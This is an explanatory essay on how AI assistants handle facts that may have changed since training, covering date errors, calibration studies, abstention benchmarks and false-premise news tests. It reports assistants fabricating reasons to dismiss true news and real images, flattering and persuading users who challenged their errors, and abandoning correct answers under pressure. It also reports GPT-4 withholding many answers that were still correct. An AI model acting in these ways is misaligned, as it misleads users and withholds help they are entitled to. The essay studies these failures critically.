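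In this case the search tool was off, whereas ChatGPT had one and didn't use it. Searching doesn't always correct the error, either. In early 2026, users found that in its written reasoning, Gemini sometimes treated search results about current events as satire, a simulation or a test, though its final answers were usually reasonable. In the forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes converting a website with Gemini in one of Google's coding tools. Gemini offered to add links supporting the user's statements about a current war, but every link it supplied was dead. The consumer version of Gemini gave the user several good, current links.

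A model can also have the right date and misuse it. Landymore reported in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (January 2026) that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, gave the current year as 2026 but put 2027 two years away. That gap would have been correct in 2025, so an association left over from text written that year is a plausible cause. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began by denying that 2027 was next year but corrected themselves within the same answer, and Gemini 3 got it right. In May 2025, Google had fixed an earlier AI Overviews error about the current year, according to Android Authority (2025).

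### Mistaken or dishonest?

A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false. Whether language models have beliefs in that sense is disputed, but we can still compare an answer with the information the model had when writing it.

By that standard, a model that gives 2024 for the bridge is simply mistaken if nearly all its training text points to 2024. A model that gives the old lead limit couldn't have known the new one, but its training text is full of regulations that changed, and Elbadry and colleagues found that models' internal numbers can be used to identify which facts are likely to change. Leaving out the date therefore makes the answer misleading in a way the model could have avoided. Much of the responsibility lies with the developer, who chose what the model would learn to mention.

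A model whose training text ends in September 2024 can't have the information needed to deny that an event happened in January 2026. At most, the text supports saying "I have no record of that."

The answers came closest to dishonesty when they described evidence. Perplexity's reply stated that "credible reporting or official records" did not support the user's premise, which implies that the system had checked such records. If it answered from old data, it had not checked them. Gemini's list of flaws in genuine images has the same problem. Even if unintended, a made-up explanation of why the user's evidence is fake is harder to excuse than a wrong date, which can be an honest error.

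Perplexity's reply also shows that adding a date is not enough. The statement that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" was true, but, as CJR points out, the same reply suggested that misinformation had misled the user, which cancels any warning the date might have given. CJR is concerned that confident errors like this may persuade people that someone has manipulated them.

A model's confidence matters most when a user pushes back, because that is the last chance to catch the error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model's replies used flattery and other persuasive techniques. Earp's exchange followed the same pattern, although the study wasn't about outdated facts.

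### Predicting how long an answer will last

To avoid these errors, a model first has to notice that an answer may have expired. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small model to predict how long a fact stays true, then used the prediction to lower a question-answering system's confidence:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(the fact lasts at least m)

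To adjust for the time m between its training date and the question, a model can multiply its original confidence by the chance that the answer hasn't changed. Suppose a model is 90% confident of a mayor's name, and mayors have a 90% chance of staying in office for at least one more year and a 60% chance of staying for at least three. One year after training, the adjusted confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. After three years, it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.

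Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions, 157 of which had different answers in 2018 and 2021. The systems had learned from 2018 data. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

| Confidence in 2021 | System answering from memory | System reading 2018 Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Lowered equally for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
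| Lowered by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Set to zero for answers known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The duration predictions roughly halved the error, but the second row accounts for most of that improvement. Lowering confidence across all facts therefore helped more than identifying which facts were doubtful. Giving the second system a 2021 copy of Wikipedia without adjusting its confidence left the error at 0.370.

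The predictions also helped decide when to search. When the first system searched only if it predicted at least a 50% chance that the fact had changed, it searched on 46% of the questions and answered 20.5% of all questions correctly. Always searching got 19.6% right. The difference is only about three questions, so the system did about as well with less than half the searches.

The method counts from the training date and ignores when the fact began. If mayors serve four years and one was three years into her term when the data ended, her name is correct for one more year, but the method treats it as correct for four.

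Later researchers classify questions rather than answers. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) separated "evergreen" questions, whose answers stay the same, from "mutable" ones. They tested whether 12 language models could tell the two apart, trained a small multilingual classifier to do so, and used the distinction to help explain when GPT-4o looks things up.

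*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) uses twelve classes based on the expected time until an answer changes, and also distinguishes steady rates of change from unsteady ones. That distinction is needed for a question like "Is the bridge open?" The answer could change in any month during construction, but may stay the same for decades after the bridge opens. A model that always treated the question as urgent would search too often after the opening, and one that never did would miss the opening.

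### Do models hold back when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models withhold answers they can't support, covering 20 models and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. To test for outdated knowledge, it compares the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated question set, one from before the newest model's training cutoff and one from after. If an answer changed between the two versions, the model was supposed to abstain, though an approximate answer with a warning about the training cutoff also counted as abstaining.

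On these questions, models that answered more accurately overall tended to abstain less often when they should have abstained. Model size made almost no difference across the full set of tests. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models an average of 24% worse at abstaining than the versions they were built from. That average covers every kind of unanswerable question, so it doesn't show how much reasoning training affects outdated ones.

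The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. This is troubling for honesty because the user may see only the more confident answer. But reasoning text isn't a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, and some of these models had learned to write "Wait" and question themselves routinely.

The scoring of outdated questions also has a weakness. Suppose two football clubs have coaches of similar standing, and one club changed coach in November 2024. The training data of a model with an earlier cutoff doesn't show which club that was, yet to score well the model must abstain on the question about that club and answer the one about the other. The sensible response to both questions is to give the last known coach's name and the date of that information.

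A cautious model can withhold answers that are still correct. GPT-4 abstained on 86% of the 322 questions that Zhang and Choi gave it in 2023, including 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. Almost half of its abstentions were on questions whose answers had not changed.

Instructions can make a large difference to whether a model admits it doesn't know something. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without much increase in needless abstentions. Pęzik and colleagues told every model in their news test to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions about news from after the last break in their knowledge, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13%.

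### When a model believes too much

It would be easy to conclude from the Maduro case that models should trust their users more. But people also ask about things that never happened, by mistake or to get a model to repeat a lie. How far a report should move the model depends on how much more often people make it when it is true:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | true) / P(report | false)

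Suppose the chance that a foreign army has captured a particular president since a model's training cutoff is 1 in 1,000. If users mention such a capture 10,000 times as often when it has happened as when it hasn't, one mention raises the probability that it happened to about 91%. If they mention it only 100 times as often, the probability rises to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and a model can't easily learn the real ones. But even at 9%, a model that can search in seconds shouldn't flatly deny the claim, though the probability is much too low to repeat it as news.

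*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested assistants for the opposite error, believing something false, using same-day BBC news from February 2026. The researchers changed one detail in each question about a real story. For example, the BBC had described the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the altered question asked who the six survivors were and offered the victims' description as one of the answers. All four assistants could search the web, and each had scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions.

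| Assistant | Noticed the false detail | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Each question had six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Grok 4 often found the right answer without mentioning the false detail, while Claude often noticed it but still picked a wrong option. Claude's kind of failure is probably less harmful to a reader, because the answer at least contains a warning. The researchers tested each model on 100 English questions written to mislead, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users get false answers.

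The same company's assistant rejected true news in January and went along with most of the false details in February. Maduro's capture contradicted what the model had learned in training, and the assistant didn't search. The altered details in February fitted real events, and searches turned up articles that seemed to support them. Making a model accept claims more readily would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

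Chatbots can make both errors about the same event. After the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, chatbots including Perplexity and Grok denied the shooting and named the wrong suspects, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models repeated false claims then circulating online, both before and after the charity published articles about those claims.

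A persistent user can also talk a model out of a correct answer. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers repeatedly disputed correct answers about the climate. All fifteen models eventually accepted some incorrect statements, though not on every question. A user's insistence is therefore poor evidence either way, and a model should base any change to its answer on a source it can check.

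### What a truthful answer needs

In the news study, the assistants' accuracy on North American news fell by 31 to 46 points when search was turned off. They still got 51% to 61% of the five-option questions right, by informed guessing or from older knowledge, so a model without search can sound well informed about news it has never seen.

Developers leave much of the decision about when to search the web to the software. OpenAI says in marketing quoted by CJR that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". Companies don't disclose how that choice works. Searching for every question would be slower and more expensive, so some selectivity is reasonable, but CJR argues that failing to search on a plain question about current events is a product defect that users shouldn't have to anticipate.

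Anthropic is more specific in its published instructions, described earlier. It tells Claude to note that its information may be outdated and to suggest a web search. Outsiders can't easily compare this with other companies' instructions. In the news study, the researchers could quote default system prompts for only two of the five leading systems, Claude and Grok.

Even stating a cutoff can be complicated. In June 2026, the magazine Stuff gave December 1, 2025 as GPT-5.5's knowledge cutoff but reported that Gemini had no strict cutoff. An assistant can avoid false precision by dating its source for a particular fact: "According to the last report I have, from 2025, the opening was expected in 2026."

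To answer the person who has just driven over the new bridge, the assistant should first recognize that a bridge under construction in 2025 could well be open by December 2026, and then search. If it finds the report of the opening, it can answer the question. If it finds nothing, it could reply that its information ends in 2025, so it can't confirm the opening but has no reason to doubt it.

How much the assistant should check also depends on what the user wants. If the driver asks for help writing a letter about the tolls, the assistant can accept without checking that the bridge has opened, because the driver will know if that's wrong. If another user reports that the bridge has collapsed and asks for a warning to send to the whole city, the assistant should look for confirmation first and say in the draft if it found none.
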